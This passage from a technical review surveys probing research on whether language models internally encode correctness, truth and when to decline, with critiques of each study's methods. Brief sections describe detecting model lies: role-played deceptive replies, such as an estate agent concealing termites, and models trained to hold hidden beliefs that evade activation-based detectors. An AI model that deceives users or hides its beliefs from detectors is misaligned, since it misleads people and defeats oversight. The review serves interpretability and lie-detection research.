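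The trivia direction performed robustly with only 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as it did with the full set. The researchers take this as evidence that the model encodes correctness along a line. Few examples were also enough partly because the method only has to estimate two averages.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions were at the low end of the direction, lower on average than questions the models answered incorrectly. The training labels can't explain this difference, because both kinds of reply were labeled wrong. The difference suggests that the direction is related to whatever makes a model decline to answer, but the researchers didn't steer the models along it, so they can't tell whether it influences that decision.

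### Individual facts

A model that recognises a film may recall its director but not its release date. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal in the activations of whether a model can recall a particular fact. They wrote incomplete statements about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". For about half of the entities (1,865 of 3,669), Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one of the facts but not all of them.

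The researchers labelled facts by how highly the model ranked the tokens of the correct answer, rather than by grading its answers. A fact was "known" if more of these tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. They then trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the incomplete statement.

The probes had a test AUROC of 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. That is higher than any of the trivia direction's scores in the table above, but the task is also easier. A token ranked 400th counts towards "known", though the model would almost never produce it, and tokens between the two extremes don't count. The probe therefore separates facts the model has some knowledge of from facts it ranks very low, which isn't the same as separating right answers from wrong ones.

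The study's main baseline is also weak because it reflects only how common the two labels are. A classifier might do well using only the type of fact requested. For instance, the digits of a year are probably among a model's most likely tokens after "The release year of the movie", whichever film is named. A text-only classifier like the one used for trivia would have tested this.

The probe was fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Its accuracy in Gemma 2 2B was 0.82 on the original statements, 0.80 when the researchers put the entity's name in single quotation marks, and 0.79 when they added an unrelated sentence about a cat at the start. It fell to 0.76 when they preceded the statement with the same fact phrased as a question. It fell most, to 0.65, when they began the prompt with other facts about the same entity. This is a problem in practice because a real conversation about a film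 is likely to mention several facts about it.

### Misconceptions and computer code

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, tested pre-answer prediction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common human falsehoods. They trained a probe at every layer, at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the probes' scores. With $L_l$ as the score at layer $l$ and $m$ layers in total, the prediction is

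$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l$$

Each of six models then wrote its answer, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the answer contained any factual error. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The paper reports that HalluTracer had the best AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and question set. In 18 of these combinations, however, the prompt contains a finished statement and the probe predicts whether it is true. Only the six TruthfulQA results concern answers the model had yet to write, and HalluTracer was best in five of them. It beat HalluGuard, a method that reads the completed answer, by 15 to 29 points. But HalluGuard's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.61, so this doesn't show that predicting errors before an answer works better than detecting them afterward. The closest competitor, which also reads several layers before the model answers, was within 4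 points of HalluTracer on every model.

Code is easy to judge because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench collection. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, which attempts would pass.

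Di Cicco suspected the probe might be detecting prompt length, since longer tasks tend to be harder. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.66, and more flexible versions did no better. He then used a straight-line fit to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, and subtracted the predictions. The probe still scored 0.84 on the remainder, so prompt length explains little of its success.

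Difficulty is the more serious alternative explanation, and he didn't control for it. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, so a baseline using only these labels would have been informative. The model was also limited to 1,024 tokens per attempt, so it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens. A probe could then do well by predicting how long a solution would be.

The result is also less precise than reported. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, computed over 50 random divisions of the same 444 tasks. These divisions overlap heavily, so the interval mostly measures how much the score depends on the division. A standard approximation for an AUROC of 0.88 on this many tasks gives about ±0.035. Even with this wider interval, the probe clearly scores above the length baseline.

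Di Cicco's result doesn't conflict with the failure on GSM8K, because he trained his probe on programming tasks, whereas the direction that failed on mathematics was learned from trivia. Neither study tested whether a direction learned from code works on factual questions, or the reverse.

### When the prompt contains the possible answers

With an open question, the probe takes its reading before the answer exists. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so the model can evaluate each option as it reads it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied this in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. They trained a linear probe at the line break after each option to predict whether that option was right.

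The paper isn't clear about what "right" means. In some places the label is the true answer, and in others it is the option the model will select. The two usually match when a model does well on easy questions, but a probe for the model's choice wouldn't measure whether that choice is correct.

The researchers then applied the same probe, without retraining it, to 100 questions that only required copying. For example, one prompt stated that an object was white and asked for its colour. The probe separated right from wrong options perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 across many layers. This suggests that the probe had learned something more general than facts about science. It may have learned to detect whether an option fits the rest of the prompt, since the prompt contained the correct answer.

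They also trained probes to predict which of the four options the model would choose. In the middle layers, the probes could already predict the choice at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". To test whether the probes detected the chosen option's position or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in place. The probe at the line break still identified the option's position but no longer identified its letter. In the late layers, just before the answer, the probe identified the letter but not the position. The model apparently chooses an option first and then finds its letter.

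Wong and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the signal for each option. In one experiment they swapped the text of the right option with that of another, so if A had been right, it now had a wrong answer beside it. They then restored only the activations' original values along the probe direction after each of the two options, matching them by letter. The original letter regained 75% of the score it had lost in Llama and 38% in Qwen. The direction seems to act partly as a mark on the chosen option, and moving the mark pushed the models towards an option whose text was wrong.

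A probe could read the winner's identity at the line break after the last option, but restoring it there had almost no effect. Restoring it at the opening bracket just before the answer letter had a strong effect. So the information at the line break doesn't directly control the letter, which depends on what the model computes closer to its answer.

### Which layers carry the signal

In the trivia experiments, the early layers were poor predictors, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer was about halfway through three models (layer 14 of 32 in Llama 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, and 18 of 36 in Ministral 8B). The best layer was later in the DeepSeek model (44 of 64) and Qwen 2.5 7B (22 of 28), and almost at the end in Llama 70B (76 of 80).

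This order fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the models they studied retrieved the fact itself only in higher layers. Until a model begins to retrieve a particular fact, it would have little basis for predicting whether it will succeed. Tamoyan and colleagues found an earlier signal in Gemma 2 2B, where probe accuracy levelled off at about the fifth layer and dipped slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, an older model, probe accuracy improved steadily over more layers. Part of the early signal in Gemma could come from the type of fact, which the model can identify before it retrieves anything.

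A probe on late layers might measure only how strongly the model favours one first token. Neither Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nor Di Cicco used the model's own token probabilities as a baseline. Di Cicco searched only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so his study doesn't show when the signal first appears. His probe was better at layer 30 than at the last layer, but the differences were tiny.

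The best layer may matter less than these figures suggest, because many layers hold overlapping information. In all 18 comparisons in Guo and colleagues' HalluTracer experiments, their average over all layers did better than the single layer that performed best on the training data, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Giving each layer its own weight, using a classical method that accounts for how the layers' scores vary together, changed the AUROC by at most 0.7 points. With one-sixteenth of the training data, the simple version of this weighting did worse than the average in every case, because it had too many quantities to estimate. All these comparisons used statements already in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about pre-answer prediction.

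### Whether larger models have a stronger signal

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the signal was strongest and most consistent in Llama 70B. It had the best AUROC on trivia and Olympic medals, and its directions transferred between the largest number of question sets. But it tied with Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of its size, on cities, and it was second from last on birth years (0.71) and last on GSM8K. One large model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

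The Pythia models are better suited to this question because they were designed for comparing sizes. Tamoyan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.55 at 70 million parameters, 0.84 at 1.4 billion, 0.86 at 6.9 billion and 0.85 at 12 billion. They also report that the probe's gain in accuracy over the baseline grew steadily with size, from 0 to 12 percentage points, but this happened because the baseline fell. The larger models knew more of the facts, which made the two labels more balanced and lowered the baseline from 82% to 67%. The probe's own accuracy was 82% for the smallest model and 79% for the largest. The signal apparently appears only once a model reaches a certain size, and beyond that, size made little difference in this series.

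On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the probes' AUROC in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 0.75 at 7 billion parameters to 0.80 at 14 billion and 0.81 at 32 billion. The last increase is smaller than the variation between test folds, and each model wrote its own answers, so the probes had different errors to predict.

Tamoyan and colleagues also probed Pythia 1.4B at every 5,000th training step. Before training, the probes did no better than the baseline. Their accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, although the model was trained only to predict the next token.

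## Do models represent whether a statement is true?

A pre-answer probe predicts whether a model is about to answer correctly, whereas a truth probe predicts whether a statement the model has read, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", is true. The label depends on the world and not on the model's performance, so "Hungerford is in France" is false even for a model that has never come across Hungerford. In most of these experiments the model writes nothing, and researchers save its activation at the end of the statement, where it can depend on every word.

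### Labelled statements and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a statement is true from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six subjects: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. To check that the network wasn't just learning facts about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did well, and they concluded that the activations reveal whether a statement is true. The paper's title goes further than this conclusion, because a model isn't lying when it reads somebody else's false statement.

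Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and kept the best of ten probes for each subject and layer. Accuracy on subjects left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%. Accuracy was highest for capital cities, a subject that overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, accuracy fell from 83% to 41% on scientific facts and from 72% to 56% on companies. Five of the six probes they tested this way did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 17% on the negated facts, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. The real probes did better than that, but they tended to make the same mistake. They may have measured something like how well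 the words fit together, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" often occur together with or without a "not".

More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative version of every test statement to the training data, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 53–60%, depending on the layer. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but stops doing so when the data changes even slightly.

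### Separating truth from polarity

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on affirmative and negated statements together. These probes worked on new topics and new types of statement, while probes trained only on affirmative statements again failed on negated ones. The results did not settle whether the model has one truth direction for all statements or a separate direction for each type.

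Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions account for most of the pattern. They call a statement's being affirmative or negated its polarity, and they approximate the activation for statement $j$ on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, $t_P$, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

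| Statement | Shift from the topic's average |
|---|---|
| True, affirmative | $t_G + t_P$ |
| False, affirmative | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| True, negated | $t_G - t_P$ |
| False, negated | $-t_G + t_P$ |

The table explains the failure on negation. If a probe sees only affirmative statements, the difference between its two averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so it learns the sum of the two directions. The gap between true and false negated statements along that sum is proportional to

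$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If the two directions are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. That ranking would produce below-chance scores like those Levinstein and Herrmann found, although they used nonlinear probes on a different model.

In Llama 3 8B, at layer 12, the general direction separated true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from it that also adjusts its cut-off for this polarity. When they left one topic out of training and tested on it, the classifier was right 93.9% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements, scored 94.6%. The accuracy on new topics therefore seems to come mostly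 from the balanced training data. Their classifier did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or".

The study answers the negation criticism for simple factual sentences, but it doesn't rule out other features that correlate with truth, because true and false statements about cities could still be separated after the researchers removed both directions. A direction learned from what remained didn't work on other topics, which suggests that the model also has cues specific to each topic. The two main directions explain over 60% of the variation once topic averages and variation unrelated to truth are removed, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations.

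Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on role-playing scenarios, such as one where the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Of the 208 replies they collected, they kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. They left out the other half, mostly because their truth was ambiguous or they fitted neither category. The classifier was 94% accurate on the replies they kept. In the termite example, the prompt contains the fact that makes the reply false, so the classifier could succeed by detecting a conflict with the prompt, which is closer to grounding than to knowledge of the world.

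### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes depend on labels from people who know which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. Then they fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ for "Yes" and $p(x^-)$ for "No", by minimising

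$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\bigl[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Bigr)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second term discourages the probe from always outputting 0.5, which would also make the first term zero. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Outputting 0.5 for both would give a total of 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

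The loss is the same if a probe swaps true and false throughout. For each test set, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy, so the evaluation used labels, though only for one binary choice.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of CCS's gain over the models' own answers came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. Without T5, the average gain falls from four points to about two.

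Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The proof shows only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, or training might not find them.

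So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS training finds. They used pairs of texts in which one calls a film review positive and the other calls it negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not track Alice's beliefs, and could instead be detecting whether the word she used matches the word at the end of the text.

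The consistency condition may not contribute much. A simpler method takes the differences between the paired activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, with no requirement about probabilities. In Burns and colleagues' own results, it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree more often than their accuracies would suggest. Both pick up whatever differs most prominently between the two texts, which in a clean dataset is often whether they are true.

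Bürger and colleagues avoid this problem by using labels to specify the feature to look for. In their test on new topics, CCS averaged 84.8% and varied widely between runs. But labels can't show whether a probe has found what the model treats as true or what people know to be true. Farquhar and colleagues concede that nobody has a well-defined way to label a model's own knowledge.

### Statements the model knows nothing about

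"The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for treating the statement as either true or false. A probe with only two labels must still choose one. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third label, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Its probe also examines every token in a statement, because the informative token may not be the last.

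They compared methods on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-label probes, including Bürger and colleagues' classifier, often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when the researchers allowed them to abstain. They also transferred poorly from one dataset to another. This test was harder than the one they passed in 2024, because each probe learned from one kind of statement instead of five and the test included a category absent from its training. The new three-label probe handled invented statements better and transferred better between datasets.

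Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode "neither true nor false" as a distinct signal. But unfamiliar names alone are enough to identify the invented statements, and models recognise names well even when they can't recall the facts. A probe could therefore label a statement about the invented place "Staakess" as "neither" without the model assessing where Staakess is. Statements about real but obscure places would better separate the two explanations.

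Their second conclusion is that truth and falsehood aren't opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else, and the two directions weren't exactly opposite. This training scheme can produce that result even when true and false are opposites. Suppose activations held two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, −2) for invented ones. The true and false averages are exact opposites, but the difference between true statements and the average of the other two groups is (1.5, 1), and for false statements it is (−1.5, 1). The cosine similarity of these directions is about −0.38 rather than −1, because both also point away from the invented statements. The finding supports an extra dimension for unknown things more than it supports an asymmetry between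 true and false.

The study also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes, which Bürger and colleagues had left for future work. The researchers cut each statement off before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steered the activation there. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the right ending, "Latvia", than that of a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations with their own direction for true statements, 0.41 with Bürger and colleagues' direction and 0.16 with a plain difference of means. So a direction learned from finished statements has some influence on which fact the model writes next.

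### The geometry of right and wrong answers

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, asked how many directions such a signal needs. They gave 11 models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA with answers the dataset marks as right or wrong. They call the resulting signal correctness, but the models didn't produce the answers, so the label again records whether a text is true, not whether the model answered correctly.

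A linear probe on the activations at the end of the answer had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. The researchers then compressed the activations to a few dimensions chosen for their relation to the labels. Every model scored highest with two to eight dimensions, and adding more lowered the score. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

These figures don't show how many dimensions a model uses to store truth. Extra dimensions hurt partly because a probe trained on limited labels starts to fit noise, so more data could change the best number of dimensions. A probe using one dimension already scored between 0.72 and 0.93, and using the best number added only 0.02 to 0.07.

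Within the compressed space, a very simple rule did as well as a trained classifier. With $\mu_c$ as the average for right answers and $\mu_i$ as the average for wrong ones, the score for an activation $x$ is

$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|} + e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}$$

An activation halfway between the averages for right and wrong answers scores 0.5, and one closer to the average for right answers scores higher. More complex classifiers came within 0.02 of the linear probe, so right and wrong answers seem to differ mainly in their average activations, not in how widely those activations vary.

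Cho and colleagues tested in three ways whether the signal affects the model's answers, and the tests are not equally strong evidence. First, they steered Qwen2-7B by pushing its activations along the probe's direction while it answered 617 questions. Its error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "wrong" and 52% with the strongest push towards "right". Pushing along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed the same pattern, with total effects of 3 to 10 points. The direction therefore influences the answers, but even the strongest push towards "right" left Qwen2-7B wrong on more than half of the questions.

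In the second test, erasing the direction reduced the probe's AUROC to chance. This shows that the probe needs the direction, but it isn't evidence that the model does, because the test measured detection and not the quality of the model's answers.

The third test, distributed alignment search, learns which few dimensions to swap between a right and a wrong example so that the predicted correctness flips. In five models, one to five dimensions worked best. Only this test limits the number of dimensions, and it too measures predicted correctness rather than the text a model writes.

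The simple geometry doesn't mean that models have one universal truth direction. Directions learned from TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. Bürger and colleagues' direction probably generalised for a similar reason, since they trained it on several topics and on both affirmative and negated statements.

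### Right inside, wrong outside

If activations separate true from false, they might favour the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than to the wrong answers.

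Orgad and colleagues tested the idea on models' own answers. They sampled many answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. For some questions, the model gave a wrong answer in most samples, but the probe still tended to select the right one if any sample contained it. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer but consistently produce a wrong one.

Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition. They take a set of right and wrong answers to a question $q$ and give each a score $S$. The model's knowledge of $q$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer $a$ scores higher than the wrong answer $b$:

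$$K(q) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Knowledge of a question is the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. It is external if the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal if they come from a probe on its activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge. For example, two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. If the output probabilities order three of them correctly and the probe orders five correctly, external knowledge is 0.50 and internal knowledge is 0.83. This measure is an AUROC computed within one question, so a probe gains nothing from detecting that the question is hard or its subject is obscure.

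In three open models answering factual questions, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 samples. The ranking result is strong, but recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it. The probe also learned from labelled answers, which may explain some of its advantage.

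The size of the gap depends on the questions. Cho and colleagues compared their probes with P(True), which comes from asking the model whether an answer is right. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as distance to the two averages. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, P(True) scored 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in another, while methods using the activations scored 0.93 or 0.94. Answer length alone scored 0.54, so the probe wasn't just measuring length. It could still have learned to recognize popular misconceptions, and a text-only classifier would help test this.

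A more direct test needs models whose hidden beliefs are already known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 reasoning models trained to hold such beliefs and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked on models that were only prompted to lie, especially the more capable ones, but performed much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

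## How does a model decide whether to answer or decline?

A model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one, so a signal about correctness doesn't necessarily affect behaviour. It could plausibly affect whether the model declines to answer. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" were at the low end of the trivia correctness direction, but that pattern doesn't explain what makes a model decline. Some researchers have looked for the cause in features that respond to unfamiliar names. Others have tested whether a model declines because it has low confidence in its best answer.

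### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active, at the name's last token, almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones. The score of a feature for known names was

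$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

The best feature for unknown names was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best feature for known names was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

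In the 2B model, the scores peaked around layer 9. Two of the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that copy facts from the name to the final position are in layers 18 and 20. The features in layer 9 can therefore only reflect what is available before this copying step, such as how much the model associates with the name, and not whether the step finds the requested fact.

The researchers found these features in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. They then steered the chat version, which Google had also trained to decline some questions. When they added the unknown-name direction, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

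These pushes were about twice the length of the activation itself, so they may have disrupted the model in other ways. A second experiment avoids this problem because it adds nothing. For every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the researchers removed the part that writes along the unknown-name direction $d$, scaled to length one:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

The edited model declined far less often, which is good evidence that the chat model relies on this direction when it declines. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

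The same directions also affect recall. Steering towards "unknown" reduced attention from the final position to the name, even when the name was famous, and steering towards "known" increased it. A model steered towards "unknown" may therefore decline partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact.

The features had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted this answer only slightly.

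Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that could predict errors on questions the model did answer. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, they found one that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, measured at a formatting token just before the answer. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model had declined none of these questions, so a signal of uncertainty before the answer isn't always enough to make a model decline.

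### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features of this kind affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features to imitate Haiku's small per-token networks. For a single prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features strengthen or weaken which others. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku itself.

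One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the usual chat formatting, Haiku continued a sentence about him with "Pickleball", a reasonable completion because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. In chat format, Haiku apologised and replied that it had no definite record of him.

The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt strengthened this group, which suggests that Haiku starts every chat with some tendency to decline. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthened it further.

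When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead, features associated with him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default unless recognizing the name overrides that default.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

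Contrary to prediction, activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku decline, although a similar intervention had worked on a famous player in Gemma 2 2B. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose examples that their method could explain, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

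### A familiar name without the fact

If recognising a name suppresses the default of declining, a model could answer a question about a familiar person without having the requested fact. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Haiku declined when they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

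None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers activated them, Haiku invented a paper. For Karpathy, several known-entity and known-answer features were already active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. Weakening them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led Haiku to decline.

The interventions support the explanation in both directions, but for only one natural hallucination. In that example, the features responded to a familiar name, when the decision to answer should have depended on whether the model could recall a particular paper. Once Haiku began to answer, it could still produce a plausible title from its associations with Karpathy.

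Errors that draw on such associations may be hard to prevent through training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a model to decline 1,000 questions that had led to such errors, but the model then declined only 33% of new questions of the same kind.

Models don't always decline when a name is unfamiliar, either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models with questions about invented subjects, covering 15 relations (kinds of fact). The models should have declined every question, but they often invented answers, especially for relations where a single linear map can convert a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The correlation between a relation's linearity and its rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models, although 15 relations are too few for precise estimates.

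The paper's proposed explanation is that such a map makes it easy to generate a plausible value for a subject the model has no facts about. Models may still decline by default, but this explanation suggests that the default can fail even when no familiar name suppresses it. Whether a model declines seems to depend on the kind of fact requested as well as the name.

### Confidence before an abstain option

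A model could also decline because it has compared possible answers and none has enough support. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this in a four-phase experiment with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They took 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA and turned each into a choice between the right answer and three wrong ones. One question asked who won a particular engineering award in 2010, and its options included two other scientists and "Golden Gate".

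In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers calibrated the probability GPT-4o gave its chosen option with temperature scaling, using a separate set of 1,000 questions. They call the result calibrated confidence. It comes from the model's output, so it is only an indirect measure of any confidence signal in the activations.

GPT-4o's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions but only 0.75 on the main questions, the ones used in the experiment itself. For Gemma, the figures were 0.81 and 0.63. With 1,000 questions in each set, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

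In Phase 2, the models could decline to answer by choosing a fifth option. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined 56.6%.

The researchers then predicted Phase 2 abstention from Phase 1 confidence, which they had measured before declining was possible. Their regression was

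$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

where Diff is GPT-4o's accuracy on a question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. For GPT-4o, the confidence coefficient was −4.87 when confidence was the only predictor, so raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points near the middle of the curve.

GPT-4o was reportedly equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. That threshold comes from the regression with all the predictors. With confidence as the only predictor, the reported coefficients give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The prompt's advice to be cautious probably affected the threshold too.

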